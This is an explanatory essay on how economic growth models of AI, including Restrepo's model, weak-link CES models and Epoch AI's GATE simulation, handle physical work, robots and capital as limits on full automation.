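# Physical capital, robots and manual work as limits on full automation in AI growth models

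## Full automation, physical work and the capital it needs

Growth models are equations that relate an economy's output to the people, machines and knowledge used to produce it. Over the past decade, economists have increasingly applied them to artificial intelligence (AI), asking how output and wages would change if machines took over human work and, in some cases, when that would happen. The end point of these exercises is full automation, in which machines can do every task that people now do for pay.

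A large part of that work is handling information, which an AI system with enough computing power and good enough software can take over. Another large part is physical work such as lifting, driving, cutting, wiring, cleaning and nursing. Automating it also requires building robots and vehicles, the factories that make them and the power plants that run them. Economists call such durable productive goods physical capital. This construction plays only a minor role in some models. In GATE, for example, a simulation from the research group Epoch AI, machines take over tasks as computing power and algorithms improve. If the construction takes many years, automation will arrive later than such models predict.

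A cognitive task is one whose inputs and outputs are information, so that somebody could do it through a computer: auditing accounts, say, or planning a delivery route. A physical task requires moving or handling things, and so a body, a vehicle or a machine. Most jobs contain both. Inspection sits awkwardly between them, because what comes out of looking at a corroded pipe is information, but somebody has to get a pair of eyes behind the boiler first. (With a camera already in place the task is cognitive. Without one it is physical.)

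### How a growth model makes output

The usual starting point is a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from what it puts in. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the field that they revised in 2025, write it as

Y = F(AK, BL)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. A and B stand for technology. A higher A makes each machine more productive, and a higher B does the same for each worker. If K and L both double, so does Y.

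The benefit of adding machines depends on how easily they can replace people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 0.5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5; if they use 2% more, it is 2. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits output. A bakery with ten ovens and one baker, for example, gains little from an eleventh oven. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity between capital and labour at one or less. This is why lasting growth has needed technology that makes workers more productive, by about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

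Capital, unlike labour, is an accumulable factor. An economy can turn part of its output into new machines, which then add to output, but it cannot turn output into extra adult electricians. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make the same contrast between computing hardware, which an economy can accumulate per person, and human brains, which it cannot. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) credits the economists Ray and Mookherjee with the further point that, because of this asymmetry, capital accumulation alone can drive automation forward step by step.

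While production still depends on people, accumulation runs into the baker problem. If machines can replace people perfectly, the formula becomes Y = AK + BL, where A is how many machines one machine can build in a year. For example, say a robot can do every job in the economy, including every job involved in making robots, and ten of them can build one more each year after replacing worn-out ones. If all their output goes into more robots, the stock doubles about every seven years, with no new inventions or workers. If engineers also keep raising A, the growth rate rises too. Growiec and Prettner explain that even without perfect replacement, accumulation alone can sustain growth once the elasticity passes some threshold above one, which depends on the other numbers in the model.

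The analysis so far treats work as a single input, whereas a task-based model divides it into tasks. In the version that Trammell and Korinek present, output requires many tasks, all of them hard to replace with one another. Some can be done by either machines or people, and the rest only by people. When capital is plentiful, machines do every task they can and people do the rest. Each time the share of tasks left to people halves, each remaining task gets twice as much labour. Partial automation therefore acts like an improvement in workers' productivity, and the economy still needs workers. Once machines can do every task, they become perfect substitutes for people and the robot arithmetic above applies. Physical tasks matter because they may be the last that only people can do.

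### Four milestones

Writers on AI and growth often run together four events:

1. AI can do all cognitive tasks.
2. Machines can do all tasks, physical ones included.
3. Machines actually do all tasks.
4. Output growth accelerates.

The terms used for these events make them easier to confuse. Trammell and Korinek define artificial general intelligence as the ability to do all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, which is the first event on the list. They reserve "transformative AI" for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself. Growiec and Prettner use the same term for AI that lets machines outdo people at all work of economic value, and that would therefore, "if implemented", replace human labour completely. The qualifier "if implemented" matters because machines could be able to do the work without being used to do it. Growiec and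 Prettner also list published forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI, with dates from 2027 to 2047, but some of these are for AI that matches people at cognitive work and others are for machines that outperform people at everything.

Installing a heat pump, an electric appliance that moves heat from the outside air or the ground into a house, shows how far apart these events can be. According to the Energy Saving Trust's *Heat pump installation* (2026), a guide for British households, the installer first works out how much heat the house needs, picks a pump and radiators to supply it, and writes a quote. The work on site then takes a few days. The installer sets up an outdoor unit that can measure 1 metre by 1.5 metres, builds a platform if the ground is unsuitable, fits a hot-water cylinder, puts in larger radiators where needed, replaces narrow pipes and flushes the system. A separate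 electrician often does the wiring. The installer then checks for leaks, bleeds out air, balances the radiators and explains the controls to the residents.

*Heating, Air Conditioning, and Refrigeration Mechanics and Installers*, an entry in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists the same mixture of tasks. They include studying blueprints, scheduling customers and recording faults, as well as brazing joints, drilling through roofs and hoisting components into position. Among workers who answered O*NET's survey, 71% said they use their hands continually or almost continually, and 48% said they work in cramped spaces or awkward positions every day.

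To do the cognitive part of the job, AI has to handle the sizing, diagnosis, paperwork and phone calls as competently as a skilled installer. Some of this software exists. A UK government report on survey and design tools includes one from the company Geo that estimates a home's heat loss and the right size of heat pump from smart-meter data alone. Nobody has to visit the home to make these estimates, but somebody still has to install the pump.

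Machines can do the whole job only if a robot can get the unit off the van, drill the wall, braze a joint in a cupboard and detect any leak from the joint. One robot that did this reliably would be enough to show that they can, however much it cost.

Machines can do the job only if there are enough of them at the right price. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts employment in the heating and cooling trade at about 410,000 in May 2025, excluding the self-employed. If each robot worked twice a person's hours, replacing these workers would still take about 205,000 robots, plus vans, chargers, spare parts and factories. The trade accounts for only about one American job in 380. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which a robot costs a fixed amount of output. Firms then build robots only once investing in them yields more than investing in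 equipment for human workers, and rising wages make this happen sooner.

Robots in a single trade would barely affect national output. For growth to take off through production, machines have to replace people in enough of the economy that they can make more machines. That includes the mines, foundries, chip plants and lorries needed to supply both heat pumps and robots.

The four events also don't have to happen in the order listed. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines replace people only in making capital goods. The stock of machines can then grow fast while consumer services still depend on human labour, and in one special case consumption grows fast too. AI that automates research might also speed up growth before machines have taken over production. However, a natural resource in fixed supply can hold growth down even after machines do everything.

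### How much work is physical

Labour statistics mostly describe jobs rather than tasks, so it is hard to say what share of tasks is physical, and the available measures disagree widely. The narrowest measure counts only factory work, listed as "production" in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). A broader measure adds the other groups in which people work mainly with their hands. The Bureau's *Occupational Requirements Survey* instead grades jobs by the strength they demand.

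A broader measure starts from remote work. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used O*NET survey answers on nearly 1,000 occupations. They ruled an occupation out if it met any of fifteen conditions, for example if handling and moving objects is very important in it, or if most respondents work outdoors every day. By this test, people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. In *How many jobs can be done remotely?*, Wiebe (2025) reran the classification with the cut-offs half a point higher and half a point lower on the survey's five-point scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead asks people whether they actually worked from home.

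Turned round so that each gives the share of US work that might count as physical, the measures run from 5.5% to almost 78%:

| What counts as physical | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Production occupations, May 2025 | 5.5% of jobs | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Production, transport, food preparation, construction, repair, cleaning and farm occupations, May 2025 | 34.3% of jobs | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
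| Jobs that demand medium strength or more, 2025 | 36.0% of workers | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Jobs that people cannot do entirely from home, 2020 estimate | 63% of jobs, 54% of wages | Dingel and Neiman |
| The same, with looser or stricter cut-offs | 41% to 75% of jobs | Wiebe |
| People who did no paid work from home, 2025 | 77.6% of people at work | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Part of the spread comes from which occupations are counted. The seven groups behind the 34.3% exclude nursing assistants and police officers, although both jobs involve physical work such as lifting patients or chasing people. Adding healthcare support, protective services and personal care raises the figure to 43.9%.

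The strength grades have a different weakness. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strength levels* classes a job as medium if the worker lifts 26 to 50 pounds (roughly 12 to 23 kilograms) for even a small part of the day, as a veterinary assistant does with a bag of dog food. A job can also need very little strength but a lot of dexterity. About 88% of phlebotomists fall in the "light" grade, although drawing blood is manual work.

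The remote-work measures mix physical work with work that needs a person present for other reasons. One of Dingel and Neiman's fifteen conditions for ruling out remote work is working directly with the public, and it was the most common reason among occupations ruled out by a single condition. By contrast, their method classed 98% of teachers as able to work from home, which made sense while schools were running classes online. Reversing that decision would lower their 37% estimate by about six points. They regard their figure as an upper bound on what people could do from home. Actual telework depends on employers' habits as well as on the tasks. They classed every computer and mathematical job as doable from home, but in 2025 more than a third of the people in those jobs did no telework.

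The share of wages is probably more useful for a growth model than the share of jobs, since such models generally weight work by what it earns. Jobs that people can do from home pay better than average, so physical work makes up a smaller share of wages than of jobs, but that share is still 54%. Physical work has a larger share in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman's method, which applies US job descriptions to other economies, gives a home-working share above 40% in Sweden and below 25% in Mexico.

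### Three possible answers

Physical work could affect full automation in three ways. The first is that it could prevent it. If machines never master certain physical tasks that the economy cannot do without, or if the machines need more energy or materials than anyone can supply, people will keep those jobs permanently.

Physical work could delay full automation. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, are hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a worked example in which an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work. Machines take over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92. The length of this delay depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. The example implies that it doubles about every three and a half years,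 but Trammell and Korinek report that the capacity of Nvidia's installed AI chips has doubled around every ten months over the past six years. At that pace, the delay between the two tasks would be about 19 years instead of 81. Both figures cover only the wait for enough computing power and exclude the time needed to build robots.

The need for physical capital could also make little difference. Growiec and Prettner assume that energy and the other hardware AI needs will be plentiful enough not to hold growth back, because enough investment can resolve or get around some of the constraints. Trammell and Korinek argue that if anyone can build machines that do all work, at whatever cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable. This is an argument against a permanent stop, but it doesn't establish when full automation would happen. A delay of two years would matter little,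 since forecasts already differ by twenty years, but a delay of thirty years would matter.

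## What growth theory predicts when machines cannot do physical work

Growth models disagree about what happens when AI does the cognitive work and people still do the physical work. Depending on the model, output rises by half and no further, grows by about 10% a year indefinitely, or takes off as it would if capable robots had been available from the start. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about how far abundant cognitive work can substitute for scarce physical work, and whether machines can eventually do the physical work too.

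### When machines can do everything

Once machines can replace people at every task, output is proportional to the stock of machines, as in the earlier robot example. All output in that example went into new robots, and growth is slower if people consume some of it. Trammell and Korinek give the growth rate as sA − d, where s is the share of output reinvested, A is again the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. With s at 40%, A at 0.5 and d at 5%, the stock grows by 15% a year, however large it gets.

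Scarce land or minerals would lower this rate, but it could still be high. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a fixed natural resource, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the resource's share of income. If that share is 5% and technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year. In an economy where capital earns a third of income and cannot replace labour, the same rate of technological improvement produces growth of about 1.5% a year. The 20% figure assumes that the resource's share stays at 5%. If machines were a poor replacement for the resource, its share would rise until growth stopped. Trammell and Korinek think this unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because sunlight delivers energy more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

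In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson estimated how full automation would affect growth. In his model, machine workers add to the human workforce once they are cheap enough. Before that point, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months.

Hanson built diminishing returns to capital into this model to keep his estimate conservative. Most of the growth comes from falling prices. He assumes that a machine worker costs as much as a computer and that computer prices halve every two years. If computer prices stayed constant, automation would raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3% in his formula. The price assumption may be fair for a worker made of chips and code, but a robot also needs motors, joints and a frame, and Hanson gives no reason to expect their prices to fall as fast. He also assumes that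 capital never wears out and can be used as soon as it is bought, so building the machines takes no time.

Hanson tried a variation in which some jobs stay human, for instance because customers want a person to serve them. If the weight of human labour in production falls from 25% to 5% instead of to zero, output doubles every 27 months rather than every 18. The slowdown is mild because he combines inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of one, so enough machines can make up for any shortage of people.

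### Human muscle as hardware

Growiec and Prettner split production into hardware and software. Hardware is everything that performs physical action, including machines, computers and human physical labour. Software is the information that directs the action, whether it comes from a human brain or a program. Hardware and software are complements, so more of one adds little without more of the other.

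Growiec and Prettner assume that machines can substitute for human muscle within hardware, and then drop human physical labour from their equations. Only human thinking can then hold growth back in their model. Once AI can replace human thinking too, output becomes proportional to hardware. They expect growth to rise towards 20–30% a year, the rate at which they say computing power has historically accumulated. For the whole economy to grow at this rate, robots and factories must multiply about as fast as computing power does.

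In Growiec and Prettner's framework, a physical task requires both hardware and software. When an installer brazes a pipe inside a cupboard, the arm supplies the force, which is hardware, and the brain judges where to put the torch and when to pull it away, which is software. Machines have long been able to match the force. If they cannot match the control, some human software remains essential, and a different equation in the framework applies. In that case, human cognitive work limits output, and long-run growth depends, as it does now, on technology that makes workers more productive. The framework therefore allows for a physical limit, but the takeoff in its main scenario assumes that AI has already overcome it.

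### Restrepo's model and the infinite cost

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, measures the difficulty of automating any task in units of computing. People and computers can both do a task, and the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

L is the labour that goes into the task, Q is the computing, and α is how much computing it takes to match one worker. If α is 100, 100 units of computing replace one worker, and if α is infinite, no amount of computing can replace a worker.

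Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires the economy to do ever more of the task or value it ever more highly. His examples include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods, all of which involve a lot of physical work. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed. He suggests hospitality, crafts and customer support as examples.

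He then makes two assumptions. Every task eventually has a finite α, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence, and total computing grows without limit. It follows that computers end up doing every bottleneck task. If only people did one of these tasks, such as laying cable, computers would produce more and more of everything else while the amount of cable-laying stayed fixed. The value of one more metre of cable would keep rising until it exceeded the cost of the computing needed to lay it. Computers would then start laying cable, though people might continue to do so too.

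After that, output grows at the same rate as computing, and wages cannot exceed the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. Labour's share of income falls towards zero. People may still do some supplementary work, because the computing is worth more elsewhere.

Restrepo covers physical work only briefly. He assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a task needs and, where necessary, treats Q as a bundle of computing and energy. The model does not represent robots separately. In *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that scarce materials, space and energy could still limit growth unless AI can replace those inputs as well as labour. They also note that Restrepo assumes the growth of computing without explaining it. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between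 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips kept improving for longer, though Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same limits. Without gains in efficiency, doubling the amount of computing would double its cost, so computing would be ordinary physical capital and could grow only as fast as the economy could build it.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes the first assumption by dividing Restrepo's tasks into cognitive and physical ones and giving at least one physical bottleneck an infinite α. In its main case, output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of cognitive and physical work, with weight β on physical work. Cognitive work grows with computing, while physical work is limited by the number of people available. Under perfect competition, workers permanently earn a share β of income, whereas in Restrepo's model their share falls toward zero.

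This lasting limit follows directly from the infinite computing requirement, α. Any quantity of computing divided by infinity is zero, so the formula X = L + Q/α becomes X = L, and only people can ever do the task. The paper mentions energy and the need to react in real time as possible reasons, but it doesn't derive an infinite requirement from either. The requirement it reports for dexterous movement is finite, at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second. It estimates the world's AI computing capacity at about 10^22 operations per second, which is already enough to control between ten thousand and ten million such machines at once. The paper also acknowledges that if the requirement is finite and computing keeps growing, the limit eventually disappears, as it does after about 92 years in its worked example.

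Even if machines need only a finite amount of computing to do a task, people will keep it if computing stops growing before it reaches that amount. This is a more plausible route to a permanent limit on automation, but it requires computing to stop growing at a low level. The physical task in the worked example takes 10^30 operations a year, and Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second. That estimate is very speculative, and limits on electricity or chip production could stop the growth much earlier, but this argument needs evidence that they would.

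Growth continues in this model even if machines can never do physical work. If physical work has a weight of one half and computing grows by about 20% a year, output grows by about 10% a year with no increase in workers, because the Cobb-Douglas function lets more cognitive work make up for a shortage of physical work. A task that always requires humans limits growth much more when the elasticity of substitution is below one.

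### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, assume an elasticity below one. They combine tasks with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For a set of equally important tasks, each done in quantity X, it is

Y = (average of X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means an elasticity below one. With ρ = −1, the elasticity is 0.5. In an economy with two equally weighted tasks, thinking and lifting, output is then one divided by the average of 1/thinking and 1/lifting. If the quantity of each is 1, output is 1. If AI supplies unlimited thinking, 1/thinking falls to zero and the average drops from 1 to 0.5. Output doubles to 2, and more thinking cannot raise it further.

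Cognitive work also becomes so cheap that people spend most of their money on physical work. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy.

An economy can be almost fully automated and still grow at an ordinary pace if automation continues. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Output grows steadily, and labour still earns about two thirds of income although people do a shrinking share of tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of about 2%.

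This result requires plenty of capital. If machines are so scarce that an automated task would get less capital than a human task gets labour, some people should stay on tasks that machines can do. Trammell and Korinek, drawing on a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, explain that if automation stays ahead of capital permanently, people and machines become interchangeable at the margin and growth depends on how fast machines accumulate. Machines in such an economy do far less than they could, because there are too few of them.

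*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a weak-link model to US data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and judge year by year whether machines did them. By this count, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They also estimate that machines get better at their tasks at least five percentage points a year faster than people do. Past growth came largely from moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. They calculate that if no more tasks had moved to machines after 1950, the loss would have exceeded all the productivity growth since then, even with existing machines still improving.

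They then simulated three futures: one in which machines eventually do every task, one in which about 3% of tasks stay human for good, and one in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In all three, output per person is only about 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The paths remain almost identical for 75 years. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but if some tasks stay human for good, it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

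The slow start reflects the assumption that AI continues the automation of the past 70 years. When Jones and Tonetti add a one-time 25% rise in research productivity, a figure they admit is somewhat arbitrary, the gain by 2040 rises from 4% to 22%. They describe all their numbers as very preliminary and name the ChatGPT estimates as the main weakness. If automation since 1950 was half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the share of past productivity growth that depended on automation falls from more than 100% to at least 45%.

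They have a simpler calculation for the case in which AI quickly takes over all cognitive work. Suppose this work earns a third of all income and becomes unlimited, while everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises by 50%. Spread over a decade, that would add about four percentage points a year to growth, and then the effect would end. With an elasticity of 0.25, output rises by 14%, and with 0.75 it more than triples.

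Most studies find an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour near 0.5. Jones and Tonetti point out that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. This is consistent with computing being a poor substitute for other inputs. However, the computers of that period couldn't do most office jobs, and AI that can do them may be a closer substitute for people.

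### What happens if workers move

The 50% estimate does not account for displaced workers moving into the remaining jobs. If accountants retrain as electricians, the economy gets more wiring as well as unlimited accounting. A CES example shows how much difference such moves make.

This example starts with a workforce spread evenly over many equally important tasks, with one unit of labour on each. ρ is −0.65, which means an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.61. The labour aggregate, a measure of all the work done, equals 1. AI then becomes able to do unlimited amounts of 60% of the tasks, and people keep doing the other 40%.

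If everyone stays put, the unlimited tasks contribute zero to the average, as in the two-task example, and each remaining task still has one unit of labour. The aggregate becomes

(0.4 × 1^ρ)^(1/ρ) = 0.4^(−1/0.65) = 0.4^(−1.54) ≈ 4.1

If all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of these gets 1/0.4 = 2.5 units of labour, and the aggregate becomes

(0.4 × 2.5^ρ)^(1/ρ) = 2.5 × 0.4^(−1.54) ≈ 10.2

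So the economy does about 4 times as much work if none of the displaced workers move, about 7 times as much if half of them do, and about 10 times as much if all of them do.

These results are sensitive to the elasticity and to the share of work that stays human. Dingel and Neiman's classification put jobs that people cannot do from home at 54% of US wages, which is an alternative to the 40% in the example:

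| Elasticity | 40% stays human, nobody moves | 40% stays human, all move | 54% stays human, nobody moves | 54% stays human, all move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.61 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.75 | 15.6 | 39.1 | 6.4 | 11.8 |

These are all one-off gains in work done, and output also depends on buildings and equipment. Ten times as much work with the same vans, drills and factories would produce less than ten times as much output. If labour and capital combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of two thirds on labour, the 4.1-fold and 10.2-fold increases in work at first raise output about 2.6-fold and 4.7-fold. Output rises by the full 4.1 or 10.2 times only once the capital stock has grown in the same proportion.

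### If one task in 20 stays human

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a few tasks that machines cannot do would hardly matter, because workers could move into them from other tasks. If people still have to do one task in 20, he writes, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The people freed from the other 19 tasks could all do the remaining one, giving it 20 times its original workforce, while machines expanded the other tasks by the same factor. Binder expects that somebody will probably have found a way to automate the last tasks by then.

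The arithmetic is right, and the result is conservative in one respect. Every task grows 20-fold, so the result doesn't require any substitution between tasks. If the economy could also shift toward the tasks that machines do, the limit would be higher: 400-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and unlimited machine work.

The figure of one in 20 matters more, because it assumes that robots already do nearly all physical work. If people still had to do 40% of the work, the same reasoning would allow output to grow only 2.5-fold, and at 54% it would not quite double. Binder gives separate reasons for thinking that AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, so the case in which people still do a small share of the work is his fallback.

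The effect on growth also depends on which tasks remain human. Jones and Tonetti think that jobs such as running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building may stay human for decades. A shortage of people to wire new factories would delay everything those factories were meant to make, whereas machines could keep building more machines despite a shortage of kindergarten teachers. Thompson and colleagues make the general point that growth may require automating only a sufficient subset of tasks.

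Retraining is the weakest part of the argument. If only a tenth of the displaced workers can do the remaining task, its workforce grows 2.9-fold instead of 20-fold. Restrepo's model allows for this limit by giving each skill its own set of tasks. In the extreme case, each skill fits only one task and nobody can move. Retraining would also have to be fast. Binder expects a fully automated economy to double its output about once a year, so it would reach 20 times its starting size in a little over four years. To keep pace, the human workforce on the last task would also have to double every year, and in the fourth year alone 40% of all workers would have to switch into it.

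Location further reduces the number of available workers. Binder's calculation treats them as a single pool, but somebody has to be present to wire a building or turn a patient in bed. If some places restrict robots, he expects production to move to places that don't. Suppose the new factories were all built in regions with a tenth of the country's workers, and nobody relocated. Those workers could support only twice the country's original output before labor ran short. High wages would attract people from elsewhere, but they would need housing.

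The last tasks may also be the hardest to automate. In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks differ in complexity, and technology gradually reaches the more complex ones (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, 2024). In Restrepo's model, when computing is scarce, machines take over each worker's tasks starting with those that need the least computing. The final twentieth of tasks could therefore take much longer to automate than the twentieth before it.

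Moravec's paradox helps a little here, because displaced workers might quickly learn the tasks that are hard to automate. That is more likely for cleaning a cluttered room than for rewiring a house. Jones and Tonetti also conclude from the paradox that machines tend to first take over the tasks that use the most human labour. The last 5% of tasks might therefore need less than 5% of the workforce, which would raise Binder's limit above 20-fold.

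The arithmetic cannot support Binder's expectation that the last tasks will be automated in time, which is a judgement about technology. In the earlier example, where computing power doubled every ten months, physical tasks were automated about 19 years after cognitive ones. If the last twentieth of tasks lagged behind the rest by that long, an economy doubling every year would reach the 20-fold limit after about four years and be short of workers for the next 15. But it would already be producing 20 times as much as when it started.

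## How simulation models of AI and growth represent physical work

The growth models above mostly assume which tasks machines can do. Simulation models estimate this year by year from spending on computers and research, so they produce dates as well as growth rates. One of the more elaborate is GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI released in March 2025. Its physical capital wears out and costs more to expand quickly, but the model has no robots. In the model, an AI system that has learned a physical task needs only a computer to perform it.

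*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) models the world economy as run by a single planner. The simulation begins in 2025 with 3.6 billion workers and annual output of $110 trillion. Every year the planner divides output among consumption, computer hardware, hardware research, software research, and all other physical capital. By default, the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

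### How an AI system learns to braze a pipe

Spending on AI first buys effective compute. A dollar of hardware initially performs about 10^18 operations a year, and better algorithms increase the effective compute from each operation. The planner uses part of this compute to train AI systems and the rest to run them. At the start of 2025, the largest training run uses 5 × 10^25 operations.

GATE ranks all tasks from easiest to hardest on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses a curve to convert effective training compute into the share of tasks AI can do. AI can do only the easiest 10% until effective training compute reaches about 10^30.6 operations. After that, every tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, and at 10^36.5 operations AI can do everything that people do for pay.

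GATE does not specify where any particular task falls on the scale. If brazing a pipe joint, one of the heat pump installer's tasks, sits at 0.8, meaning it is harder than four fifths of all tasks, AI needs about 10^35.2 operations of training to do it. But GATE also lets extra computation while the AI performs the task reduce the training needed by a factor of up to about 300. A training run of 10^32.7 operations is then enough, roughly ten million times the largest run at the start of 2025.

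The compute left over for running AI systems supplies digital workers. For each task,

digital workers = compute running the task ÷ compute needed to match one person

At 0.8 on the scale, a fully trained system needs 10^22.2 operations a year to match one person, about half of what one Nvidia H100 chip can do. A system trained just enough to braze has to compute for much longer on each joint. It needs 100,000 times as many operations, or about 50,000 chips per worker before counting better software, so the planner has good reason to leave the job to people for a while. Each further tenfold increase in training cuts the requirement a hundredfold, until it reaches the half chip that a fully trained system needs.

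Half a chip costs about $16,000 at GATE's initial prices. If every task in the American heating and cooling trade were at the same point on the scale, digital workers equivalent to its 410,000 people would need about $6.5 billion of chips. GATE does not include the 205,000 robots the trade would also need, by the earlier estimate, or the vans to take them to houses.

### A curve designed for cognitive tasks

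GATE adapts its automation curve from the model in Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he called this end point artificial general intelligence. It is the first of the four milestones, so AI could reach it without any robots.

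Physical work could still affect when AI reaches that point. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe how automation in Davidson's framework raises investment and speeds up hardware progress, which makes compute cheaper and AI better. Producing that compute requires chip plants, which somebody has to build and maintain.

Epoch AI's staff wrote the code and ran the simulations for Davidson's report, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. For GATE, they applied the same kind of curve to every task in the economy, including physical ones, but barely changed where it ends. Erdil and colleagues put Davidson's median estimate of the training needed for artificial general intelligence at 10^36 operations, while GATE's default for all tasks is 10^36.5.

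The GATE figure comes from researcher Ajeya Cotra's central estimate of the computation needed for transformative AI, which rests on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Because brains control bodies, the figure may well be high enough to cover the software that steers a robot, but it doesn't include the robot itself. Epoch AI allows a range from 10^33 to 10^41, which is wide enough to fit almost any view about the difficulty of physical tasks. Erdil and colleagues also leave training data out of the model, and they note that data could be especially expensive for tasks that involve acting in the physical world.

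### One stock of capital for all kinds of work

In GATE, the amount of brazing that gets done in a year is simply the number of people brazing plus the number of digital workers brazing:

T_i = L_i + N_i

The model combines the amounts of all tasks with a CES function like the one in the previous section, at an elasticity of 0.61, to get the labour aggregate T. Output is then

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

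K is all physical capital except computers, initially worth $450 trillion. A is a constant, so no technology other than AI improves. The formula can also include a fixed natural resource, but its default weight is zero.

Physical capital holds back output in this equation. If the labour aggregate rises tenfold while capital stays the same, output rises only about 4.5-fold. However, the effect is equally strong whether the new digital workers do accounts or braze joints. Physical tasks need no particular kind of capital in the model, so digital workers can do them even if there are no robots.

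A reviewer of the paper objected to GATE treating digital workers as labour that an economy can accumulate. The reviewer argued that firms switch copies of an AI system on and off as needed, and accumulate algorithms and specialised physical capital instead. The reviewer did not mention robots, but the model they preferred, built from algorithms and particular types of equipment, would have an obvious place for them.

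### What it costs to build quickly

Capital in GATE grows by the amount of new capital installed, I, minus wear of 6.5% a year:

change in K = I − 0.065K

Installing capital quickly carries an adjustment cost. To add I, the planner has to spend

I + aI²/(2K)

where a is the adjustment timescale, one year by default. The faster the stock grows, the more of the money goes to waste.

Suppose the planner spends an amount equal to the entire capital stock in one year. If x is the new capital as a share of the existing stock, the formula becomes 1 = x + x²/2, which gives x = √3 − 1, or about 0.73. So 73% of the money turns into capital and 27% is lost.

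The paper's parameter table describes exactly this case and gives a loss of around 70%. Epoch AI's online documentation still contained both the formula and the 70% figure in December 2026. The simplest explanation is that somebody confused the share kept with the share lost. The formula would produce a 70% loss only with a timescale of 15.6 years, but GATE's recommended range is half a year to two years.

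How fast capital can grow depends on whether the published formula or the timescale of 15.6 years is right. If the planner put all of the world's initial output into capital, the stock would grow by 15.5% a year after depreciation under the published formula, but by 5.9% with the 15.6-year timescale.

In GATE, computing capacity is much more expensive to expand quickly than other capital. With the default settings, if investment in compute equals the value of the whole existing stock, only 37% of the money becomes new capacity. Doubling the stock within a year would cost ten times its value, compared with 1.5 times for other capital. Erdil and colleagues chose the steeper costs for compute because chips depend on an intricate supply chain. Robots, which need motors, gears and sensors as well as chips, would fall under the lower costs for other capital.

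The default for ordinary capital draws on estimates from the UK economy between 1970 and 2000. Over that period the capital stock never grew by more than a few per cent a year, so the estimates are weak evidence about attempts to double the stock of machines every year.

The model by Erdil and colleagues has no construction lag for either kind of capital. They cite a study of 635 chip plants, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. They use this to set the adjustment timescale for compute at two years. This represents construction time as a cost rather than a delay, so a planner who pays enough can have the new capacity by the next yearly step.

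### How much rides on the Cobb-Douglas form

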